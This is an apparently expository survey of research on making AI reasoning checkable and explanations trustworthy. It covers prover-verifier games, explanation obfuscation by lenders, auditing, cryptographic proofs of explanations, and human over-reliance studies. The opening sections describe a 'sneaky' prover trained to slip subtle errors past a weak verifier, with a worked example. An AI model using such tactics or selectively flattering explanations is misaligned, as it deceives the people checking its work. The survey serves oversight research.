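$$\text{soundness: if } s(x) \text{ is wrong, then } v(x, s(x)) = 0.$$

In one of the problems, two flatmates paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The rooms add up to 1,150 square feet, and 1,150 ÷ 400 = 2.875, so the flatmates need three gallons and pay $75 each. Completeness requires the prover to write a solution like this and the verifier to accept it. A misleading prover wrote that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 3.25, rounded this up to four gallons, and concluded that each flatmate pays $100. The other steps follow correctly. Soundness requires the verifier to reject this solution. A person would catch the error by noticing that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, but could easily miss it by following the reasoning without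 checking the division.

Real models can't satisfy either property perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues trained the models to come closer to both over several rounds. Each round had three steps:

1. They trained a fresh copy of the small model on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it gave correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the large model by reinforcement learning. A prompt chosen at random told it either to be helpful or to be "sneaky", which meant slipping in a subtle flaw that changed the answer.
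3. They stopped when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and began the next round.

The prover's reward depended on both the answer and the verifier's score. Let $u$ be the score of a solution minus the average score of the solutions sampled with it. When $u$ was above zero, the reward was:

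| Role | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | $u$ | $-u$ |
| Sneaky | $-u$ | $u$ |

Any solution with an average or lower score got −1, whatever its answer. A helpful prover could therefore be penalised more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong but slightly convincing one. This rule still worked better than an alternative that gave a fixed penalty to every answer that didn't fit the role. With the fixed penalty, the two roles kept recognisably different styles, which probably allowed the verifier to score solutions by style without checking the arithmetic.

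As the rounds went on, the model needed more training in the sneaky role to get wrong solutions accepted, and its errors became subtler. An early solution to a problem about lemonade sales discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. The solution with the faulty division came from a later round.

The game worked with a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, the prover produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to mislead over the rounds.

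### Human checkers and the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues then collected 15,983 judgements of solutions from 75 paid contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution and no paper or calculator. When the prover was trained only to give correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate as its training went on. Its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. When the contractors judged solutions from the game's helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round.

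By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The game therefore kept the solutions about as easy to check as they had been at the start, but no easier, while the model became more accurate.

The prover trained in the game was also less accurate, a loss called the legibility tax. It solved about 60% of the school mathematics problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correct answers, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues concede that their comparison may overstate the loss, because they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

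The evidence that people can resist misleading solutions is much weaker. In the main test, the provers' wrong solutions were mistakes rather than attempts to mislead. Only a ten-person pilot used solutions from the sneaky role. Participants' accuracy fell over the rounds, which suggests that errors the small verifier misses are also hard for people to spot. But participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so the fall may reflect fatigue. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed, although they report its result in their abstract without that warning.

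### Separating the solution from the explanation

In the prover-verifier game, one model writes a solution that must both reach the answer and convince a checker. Kim and Lee split these jobs between two models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier without changing the final answer. A second, sneaky translator received the right answer and had to argue for a different one.

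| System | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly lose any accuracy. Kim and Lee call this faithful, but keeping the answer doesn't show that the translation reflects how the solver found it. The 22.3% may also make the ordinary game look worse than it is, because its prover had to write a checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap.

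They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They report only that the text generally became shorter and better structured.

The training may also produce convincing arguments for wrong answers. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator had to argue for those answers too. Kim and Lee tried to discourage this by turning the reward for convincing arguments into a penalty when the answer was wrong. But they gave every unconvincing translation a penalty of 2, while the penalty for a convincing one, with four translations per group, could be at most about 1.7. The training therefore still favoured translations that were more convincing than average, even when the answer was wrong. People might accept some of these translations, although a perfectly sound verifier would reject them all.

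### How well weaker models can use the reasoning

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful existing models' reasoning is to much weaker models. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, law school admission puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut off correct reasoning at many points and gave the part before each cut to two small models, which had to finish the problem. A model's "transfer utility" is the small models' average accuracy across all these cuts.

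| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |

The most accurate model ranked second to last in transfer utility, and Roytburg and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to have lower transfer utility. But the correlation is only −0.39, and two of the four most accurate models ranked first and third. Transfer utility correlated more strongly with the length of the reasoning (0.68), probably because short reasoning leaves out steps that a small model can't fill in.

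Because a model that can finish a correct solution may not notice a wrong one, Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether reasoning was correct, some of which contained errors the researchers had inserted. In mathematics, the small judges found more errors and raised fewer false alarms when a model's reasoning had high transfer utility. With the law school puzzles, they raised fewer false alarms but found no more errors. In science, transfer utility no longer predicted the judges' success once the researchers had adjusted for length. A judge that can redo a calculation still can't work out a missing fact about chemistry from the text.

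### Adding information from outside

Zhu and colleagues found that changing only the style of a justification didn't reliably help. They developed two methods that add information without changing the final answer.

Reflect-and-rephrase is a method for mathematics. A model compares a solution with several other attempts at the same problem, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the solution with the doubtful steps marked. If most of the other attempts at the paint problem divided 1,150 by 400 and got 2.875, the model should mark the 3.25 in the original solution as doubtful.

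Oracle-rephrase is for factual questions. A model splits the justification into claims, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each correct, incorrect or not verifiable. The first model then adds a visible note after every claim that failed.

The table shows the change in balanced verifiability, where a score of 0.5 is no better than accepting everything. The original justifications scored between about 0.63 and 0.78.

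| Method | Questions | Llama3.1-8B | Tulu3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-rephrase | GSM8K | +0.027 | +0.048 | +0.083 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | MATH500 | +0.040 | +0.024 | +0.061 |
| Oracle-rephrase | MMLU | +0.086 | +0.066 | +0.045 |
| Oracle-rephrase | TruthfulQA | +0.069 | +0.038 | +0.026 |

These gains are consistent but modest, and the raters were language models. Some of the improvement comes from making raters more suspicious. For Llama3.1-8B on MATH500, reflect-and-rephrase led raters to judge wrong answers correctly about 11 percentage points more often, but correct answers 2 to 5 points less often. The method didn't reliably help with factual questions, perhaps because several attempts can repeat the same false claim. Oracle-rephrase avoids this problem, but the reader has to trust the stronger model's notes, and someone with access to that model could ask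 it the original question instead.

### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

Most of this research is based on the assumption that people can check text that a small model can check. Kirchner and colleagues' main test supports this for school mathematics, and they were surprised by how well the training carried over to people.

Other results suggest that people and small models need different things from written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ranked third for usefulness to small models. But in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), people who read its raw reasoning reported more mental effort and frustration than people who read summaries, explanations written afterwards or solutions generated by a conventional program. The students in the study by Zhu and colleagues showed no measurable gain from justifications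 that greatly improved language models' verdicts. Layout can also make a large difference to people. In *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025), a controlled study, participants understood a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, from interactive diagrams than from the raw text.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends completeness and soundness to human checkers who make mistakes. It shows when several small checks are better than one long one. Suppose an AI system multiplies two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, and gives the result as $C$. A person can pick a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying the tables again. If $C$ is wrong, the comparison exposes it at least half the time. A wrong result therefore has at most a 1/32 chance (about 3%) of passing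 five such checks if the person makes no mistakes.

But if she carries out each check correctly only 95% of the time, the chance that a correct result passes all five falls to $0.95^5$, or 77%. More checks would catch more wrong results but also reject more correct ones. Small checks help only if they are easy enough for her to do reliably.

The method also requires knowing how likely each check is to expose an error. In a conference schedule with 100 requirements and one conflict, checking one requirement at random finds the conflict only 1% of the time. For an argument in ordinary prose, this probability is usually unknown. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and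 colleagues tested their own approach only with language models.

There is little evidence that the prover-verifier game would help people outside school mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues used one set of fairly easy problems, and their training needs known answers to tell the two roles apart. They expect the method to be less useful where such answers are hard or expensive to get. Those are also the cases where people have the fewest other ways to check a model's work.

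## Obfuscation: how explanations can hide what they claim to show

The prover's solutions became unintelligible because the training rewarded only correct answers, though nobody at OpenAI wanted that result. A bank that has refused someone a loan may have a reason to be unclear, because a clear explanation might help her challenge the refusal. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a situation adversarial when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. In a cooperative situation, such as debugging a model, both want the most useful explanation possible.

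Obfuscation means making an explanation harder to understand or check than its subject requires. The definition covers both the prover and the bank, because the reader faces the same difficulty whether or not anyone intended it.

### Forms of obfuscation

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as credit scoring. Companies and governments keep secrets, most people lack technical training, and large-scale machine learning is hard to follow even for those who have it. The last source isn't obfuscation, because the difficulty comes from the complexity of the model. If a bank used a model made of a thousand decision trees, it would be hard to follow even if the bank published every tree. But the bank can add to the difficulty in several ways, as these invented examples show.

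| Form | What the bank sends | What it could have sent |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The refusal alone | The balance that would have been enough |
| Needless technicality | "Attribution, DEP_BAL_AVG: −0.10" | "Your low balance counted against you" |
| Excess volume | Forty pages listing every input and its weight | The two or three inputs that mattered most |
| Vague reasons | "Your financial profile did not meet our criteria" | The figure that fell short, and by how much |
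| Flattering selection | The low balance, when an equally respectable method puts her age first | The result of a method chosen beforehand |

Whether something is obfuscation depends on who receives it. The forty pages would overwhelm the applicant, but an auditor may have asked for them. There can also be a good reason for secrecy, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how a bank detects them. Protecting trade secrets, which companies claim in court, is a less clearly good reason. Even a good reason justifies withholding only what has to stay secret, and the balance doesn't have to.

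Simplification is the hardest case to judge. Every short explanation leaves out most of the inputs, and Miller's survey found that people want to hear only one or two causes. A reasonable test is whether the omission changes the reader's conclusion about the question she cares about. An applicant loses nothing if the bank leaves out 30 inputs that hardly affected her score. But suppose the model refuses her because it refuses everyone under 35, whatever their balance, and the bank writes only that her low balance counted against her. The balance may have lowered her score, but she will wrongly conclude that saving would help. Leaving out the age limit is obfuscation, even if the person who drafted the letter only wanted to keep it short.

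The advice to save $14,000 is a less clear-cut case. It is correct for a 32-year-old but leaves out what happens at 34. By the same test, it is a mild case of obfuscation, because one more sentence, like those on an explanation card, would have been enough to warn her.

### Two defensible methods, two different reasons

Selection is the hardest form of obfuscation to detect, because every available explanation can be accurate. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants only on age and account balance, adding 0.01 for each year of age and 0.02 for each $1,000 in the account. It approves anyone who scores at least 0.60. An applicant who is 32 and has $4,000 scores 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40.

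For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the SHAP value of an input is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average in a reference group, which the bank has to choose. Suppose the average age is 45 among all applicants and 35 among applicants in their thirties, while the average balance is $9,000 in both groups.

| Method | Age | Balance | Reason ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
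| SHAP, compared with all applicants | 0.01 × (32 − 45) = −0.13 | 0.02 × (4 − 9) = −0.10 | Age |
| SHAP, compared with applicants in their thirties | 0.01 × (32 − 35) = −0.03 | 0.02 × (4 − 9) = −0.10 | Balance |
| Gradient, per year and per $1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Balance |

The bank could defend any of these rows. The first explains why she scored lower than the average applicant, while the second compares her with similar applicants. The gradient shows how a small change in each input would affect her score, but its ranking depends on the units. If the balance is measured in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands, its figure drops to 0.002 and age ranks first. If the bank would rather not discuss age, it can choose the second row without writing anything false.

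Bordt and colleagues similarly show that changing the reference data can move almost the entire SHAP attribution from one input to another. They identify three other choices a provider can use: the explanation method, its settings, and the exact model. For one person in an income data set, SHAP gave a large role to the first of 12 inputs, while a counterfactual method rated the ninth as most important. In German credit records with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.

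Models that make nearly the same decisions can still have different explanations. On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP values could differ for a patient about whom they agreed. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another. A bank could therefore choose between two models based on which one's explanations were more convenient, and an examiner would struggle to object if both were equally accurate.

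### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods for explaining model predictions. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top-ranked inputs, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

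The researchers turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement is stricter and counts an input only if it holds the same position in both lists. The researchers compared six methods on records of criminal defendants, credit records, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed more about the news articles, where each word is an input, than about the two sets of records. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1, so typically at most one word held the same place in both lists. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when the inputs were large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The gradient-based methods disagreed strongly when the inputs were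 single pixels, and one pair had a rank correlation of only 0.001. Disagreement also tended to be stronger for data with more inputs and for more complex models.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third appealed to intuition about which inputs should matter. Intuition favors plausible explanations, but plausibility is no guide to whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 participants (86%) who had encountered such conflicts in their own work used personal rules of thumb or had no way of resolving them. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but none of the participants described an established procedure.

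Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. The rows in the table above disagree because they answer different questions. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a better method to find. Researchers can rule out some methods, such as those that give the same explanation whatever the model does, but several reasonable ones remain.

Explanation methods can also agree without being right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that developers can control how much explanation methods agree. This may spare an engineer some confusion, but an outsider can't then treat agreement as independent confirmation. More generally, several studies reviewed by Günther and colleagues have shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations look harmless when the model is not.

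### From scrutiny to deserved trust

One reason to avoid obfuscation is that it may help people trust the providers who deserve it. The argument has three premises:

1. When an explanation makes claims that people can check, false claims come to light.
2. A provider that expects this has a reason to take care.
3. Readers can then trust the providers whose claims hold up, and distrust the others.

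Each premise is true in some conditions and false in others. The first assumes that people who see a fault will recognise it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford complain that transparency confuses seeing with knowing, and the data scientists who explained away an artificial spike at age 38 saw a fault without recognising it. People may also see faults that aren't there. Moore (2018) recalls the controversy over published emails between climate scientists. The emails contained no sign of fraud, and most of the outrage seems to have come from lay readers who judged ordinary scientific conversation by a misleading picture of how science works. An applicant who learns that a bank's model uses her postcode could mistake a harmless correction for house prices for proof of prejudice, or miss real prejudice in an input with an innocent-sounding name.

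The philosopher Onora O'Neill attacked the second premise in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, quotes her warning that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". They may write bland reports and replace honest statements with evasive ones. On this view, exposure makes people careful about what they write but not about what they do, which leads to one of the forms of obfuscation in the table.

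O'Neill's objection is strongest against a duty merely to publish something. A bank can meet that duty with "your financial profile did not meet our criteria", which no one could show to be false. Writing that $14,000 would have been enough would be riskier, because anyone with access to the model can test that claim. Requiring specific claims therefore avoids part of the problem. The bank can still choose which reason to give, however, and if it expects scrutiny it will prefer one that is specific, true and flattering.

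The bank must also have something to lose. Bordt and colleagues point out that people learn to trust an adviser over a long series of explanations that turn out well, and that the adviser has a reason to be truthful only if the relationship continues. But most applicants get only one letter. Ananny and Crawford similarly argued in 2018 that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it.

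*Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* (2025) distinguishes between disclosing information, making it accessible to the public, and allowing the public to criticise and impose sanctions, and argues that each can backfire in its own way. The first premise needs at least accessible information and the second needs some form of sanction, so disclosure alone supports neither.

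### When demands for reasons change the decision

Nguyen thinks O'Neill underestimated the harm. When experts must justify themselves to outsiders who can't follow many of their real reasons, they come under pressure to offer reasons that outsiders can follow. At first they may only invent such reasons, as when a doctor acts on trained instinct and then writes down something that fits the official criteria. Under stricter supervision, experts may avoid any action they can't justify publicly. In the end, they may adopt the public standard as their own goal. Nguyen's examples include charities that cut staff until they could no longer work effectively. They did this to score well on low overheads, a measure donors can easily understand.

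This also threatens the third premise. Readers who reward explanations they can follow may trust the experts who are easiest to follow instead of the best ones. Readers also have little time, so even those who could evaluate the real reasons may rely on a simple measure instead.

Nguyen writes about human experts, but the legibility tax in the prover-verifier game, where a model that had to convince a weak checker solved fewer problems, looks much like the second stage. Kim and Lee's translator avoided this loss by rewriting finished solutions, which resembles the doctor's paperwork. The decision stays as good as before, but the account that outsiders read may not give the real reason for it. This does little harm in mathematics, because a reader can check the rewritten argument. The loan applicant can't check her explanation that way, so it matters to her whether it gives the real reason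 or just a convenient one.

Transparency does expose bias and corruption, and Nguyen accepts that some surveillance of experts is worth the harm it does where the stakes and the risk of corruption are high. Nguyen also expects less distortion when experts answer to other experts. For AI explanations, this favours giving the applicant a short, specific claim and leaving the detailed examination to someone with the training, time and authority to do it.

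### Fixing the method in advance

A provider can't choose its explanation method, settings and reference data case by case if it has to name them before it sees any applications. In the example, a bank that had committed to comparisons with all applicants would have to tell the 32-year-old that her age ranked first. An auditor could confirm this by recomputing the explanation.

The rule shows only that the bank didn't tailor the method to her case. The bank may still have chosen a method that favors it on average. A regulator could choose instead, but there is no correct method for it to prescribe. The bank also still chooses the model, so it can train several, apply the prescribed method to each, and deploy the one whose explanations suit it best.

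### Auditing from the outside and from the inside

Applicants could pool their letters, perhaps through a consumer group, and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many letters they would need. They treat the explanation for a person $x$ as a region $R_x$ around her and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ inside it. An anchor has this form, and LIME roughly does. The error of the explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

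$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have an error above some limit, but sees only a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations. To test a rule, she needs other people from the same region. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region. If $\lambda$ is one in 10,000 and the group has collected 5,000 letters, the expected number of people from that region is 0.5. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With too few cases, every auditing procedure has at least a one-in-three chance of a seriously wrong estimate for some combination of model and explanations.

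The regions can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. A linear rule that covers a ball around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 inputs, that share is less than one person in a billion.

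This is a worst-case result for an artificial data set, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors for tables with few inputs can be auditable. Their framework also excludes SHAP, because its explanations don't come with a region. But they conclude that a group of users can never guarantee that explanations of complex models are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Even a successful audit would show only that the rules match the model locally, so the bank could still have selected a flattering rule.

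*XAudit* (2022) is more optimistic about how explanations can help auditors. In its experiments, they considerably reduced the average number of questions an auditor had to ask a model, although the theoretical benefit varied widely between methods. But the paper leaves approximate or incorrect explanations to future research, so the result doesn't cover providers that distort explanations to hide something.

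An auditor who can run the model herself can invent a thousand applicants in a tiny region, instead of waiting for real ones, and compare the model's decisions with the rule. The invented applicants must resemble real people, since a rule can fail on combinations that never occur. But Bordt and colleagues ask why she would still need the explanations. If she suspects that the model penalises young applicants, she can change the ages in a set of test applications and see whether the decisions change. With the source code and training data, she could also check whether the bank ran its explanation method properly, but she still couldn't prove that the bank's explanation was the right one among several reasonable candidates.

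This argument is persuasive for an auditor who wants to judge the model, but less so for one who wants to protect applicants. Applicants act on the letters, so someone has to check that $14,000 would have been enough.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Banks don't like to hand over their models. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to let an applicant check that the bank computed her explanation properly while the model stays secret. The system combines a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof. A commitment is a short string that the bank computes from the model's parameters and publishes. It doesn't reveal the parameters, but the bank can't later substitute others that match it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation on hidden data gave a certain result, without revealing anything else about the data.

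The system explains decisions with LIME and works as follows:

1. The bank commits to its model and to a secret random number before it receives any applications. It also commits to LIME's settings or makes them public.
2. The applicant sends her details together with a random number of her own. The two numbers jointly determine which artificial neighbours LIME generates, so the bank can't pick neighbours that give a convenient result.
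3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

Proving every step of LIME would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues exploit the fact that an answer can be easier to check than to find. LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise a loss $l(w)$. The bank doesn't prove that it carried out the search correctly. It supplies a number $g$ that, by a standard result in optimisation, can't exceed the smallest possible loss $l(w^*)$. Then

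$$l(w) - g \le \epsilon \quad\text{implies}\quad l(w) - l(w^*) \le \epsilon,$$

and a small gap shows that the bank's weights are nearly optimal, however it found them.

On three standard data sets, including the German credit records, the bank's computation took at most about a minute and a half per explanation with ordinary LIME. The applicant's check took about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. These figures are practical for a loan decision, but the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units each. The experiments don't show how long a proof would take, or how large it would be, for a much larger model.

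A valid proof prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, switching models after an audit, or quietly changing LIME's settings for an awkward applicant. A consumer group couldn't rule out all of this from thousands of letters.

But the proof covers only the computation, and LIME can be a poor guide to a complex model even when the bank runs it correctly. Günther and colleagues' results on gradients apply to a LIME explanation with or without a proof. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can't detect a model that its developer trained to produce innocuous explanations for biased decisions. Detecting one would require a proof about the training itself. The system also doesn't establish who chose the settings. If someone built a similar system for SHAP, the bank in the example could commit to comparing each applicant with people of her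 own age, and she would receive a valid proof for an explanation that named her balance as the main reason.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses an opaque model keeps some discretion over how to explain it. They also conclude that a society unwilling to allow this would have to require models that people can read directly. They expect such models to be harder to misrepresent, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this with a provider who wanted to mislead.

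## Trust and reliance: what explanations do to people's judgement

A flattering explanation benefits a bank only if somebody believes it, and an honest one can improve a loan officer's decisions only by changing which scores he accepts.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define trust as a belief or attitude about an AI system, and reliance as the behaviour of accepting or rejecting what the system produces. A person can have one without the other. A loan officer may rely on a score he doesn't trust because his manager expects him to follow it. Someone who trusts a chatbot may still check its answer elsewhere because a mistake would be expensive.

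Afroogh and colleagues point out that DARPA, the US defence research agency, made users' trust the central objective of its explainable AI programme. An explanation that makes people believe wrong answers would meet that objective. Researchers therefore measure reliance in most experiments, whether or not they also ask participants about trust.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. In the earlier formula for how well a person and an AI do together, the probability of overreliance when the output is wrong is $f$, and the probability of underreliance when it is correct is $1 - t$.

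### Reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

Under these definitions, each decision is judged by its outcome. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the person's strategy by what she could expect beforehand, which can lead to the opposite conclusion.

In a hypothetical example, a model and a loan officer both predict whether applicants will repay. The model's predictions are correct for 80% of all applicants and the officer's for 70%. But the bank's records show that for recent immigrants, the model's accuracy falls to 55% while the officer's stays at 70%. The model predicts that one recent immigrant will default. The officer disagrees and approves her loan, and she defaults.

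Judged by the outcome, this is underreliance, because the officer rejected a correct prediction. If he and the model make their mistakes independently, then among 1,000 recent arrivals the officer is on average right and the model wrong for $1{,}000 \times 0.70 \times 0.45 = 315$, and the model is right and the officer wrong for $1{,}000 \times 0.30 \times 0.55 = 165$. The officer is therefore right about two times in three when they disagree, so it was reasonable for him to trust his own judgement. The applicant was one of the 165. To do better, he would have needed information that distinguished her from the 315, which an explanation of her score might or might not contain.

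The right strategy also depends on what the officer knows. If he had seen only the overall figures, he should have followed the model, because across all applicants, every 1,000 cases include 240 disagreements in which the model is right and 140 in which he is right.

Experimenters can't see a participant's strategy, so they count outcomes over many decisions. These counts are hard to interpret when the AI is much better than the participants. Someone who is right 60% of the time and accepts every answer from an AI that is right 99% of the time has an overreliance of 100%, even though she could hardly choose a better strategy. The best-known experiments therefore use an AI about as accurate as the people it advises.

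### Small gains that hide large losses

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people, whether they worked alone or with its help. Anything that made participants defer to the AI would therefore have looked like an improvement.

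They removed this advantage in three tasks. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from law school admission tests. The AI judged 84% of the reviews and answered 65% of the questions correctly, which was close to people's accuracy without it. Some participants saw its answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the questions. Each group had about 100 people. Those judging reviews could earn an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by always following the AI.

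Participants judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the tasks, even when a researcher picked the highlighted passages by hand. For the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the handpicked highlights still called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

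On the beer reviews and the law school questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so average accuracy stayed flat. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 cancels a loss of about five points on the 8. If a study reports only overall accuracy, readers can miss a large rise in overreliance.

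One possible cause is that people read an explanation as a sign of competence, so they accept more of the system's answers, right and wrong, without weighing the particular reasons. If so, a statement that has the form of a reason but carries no information should increase acceptance nearly as much as a real explanation. Fok and Weld cite research in which explanations raised trust whatever their quality. The survey of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues is partly evidence against this account, because the rearranged charts lowered confidence in the model.

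The book review results don't fit the competence account either, because explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people would have spotted the AI's mistakes about books without help. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they had a chance to see the AI fail on easy cases and to discount it. They reported ignoring the AI more often in this task than in the others.

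Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that adapts to the AI's confidence. When confidence was low, the explanation highlighted text for both answers instead of one. People disagreed with the AI more often in those cases, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest, so by doubting it more in general, people rejected correct answers along with wrong ones.

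### Getting people to look

People may also fail to engage with explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online participants. For each picture of a meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Participants could have noticed the error by comparing the AI's list with the picture.

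Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make it harder to accept the suggestion quickly. Depending on the design, they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Group | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Followed the AI, AI wrong |
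|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | (no AI to follow) |
| Explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The AI and its explanations were the same in the last two rows, and only the way people got to them differed. The rise from 8% to 27% is therefore good evidence that many people in the middle row had not used information available to them. But forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

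We learn less from the experiment about explanations than about advice. Buçinca and colleagues report no group that saw the suggestions without explanations, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the overreliance came from the explanations. We also can't tell what people thought harder about. Someone who has to choose before seeing the suggestion, or wait for it, may study the meal more closely and still ignore the explanation.

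Participants liked the forcing designs less and found them more complex. People who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction could easily choose the one that produces the most overreliance.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that cognitive forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work. Their figures only partly support this. When the AI was wrong and participants had to name both the right ingredient and its best replacement, forcing raised the success rate from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such work and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But for identifying the right ingredient alone, the two groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such work and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

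### The price of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a third account, in which people skip checking when it takes more effort than it is worth. They argue that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, checking an AI's calorie estimate for each ingredient in a photographed meal is about as hard as estimating the meal's calories yourself.

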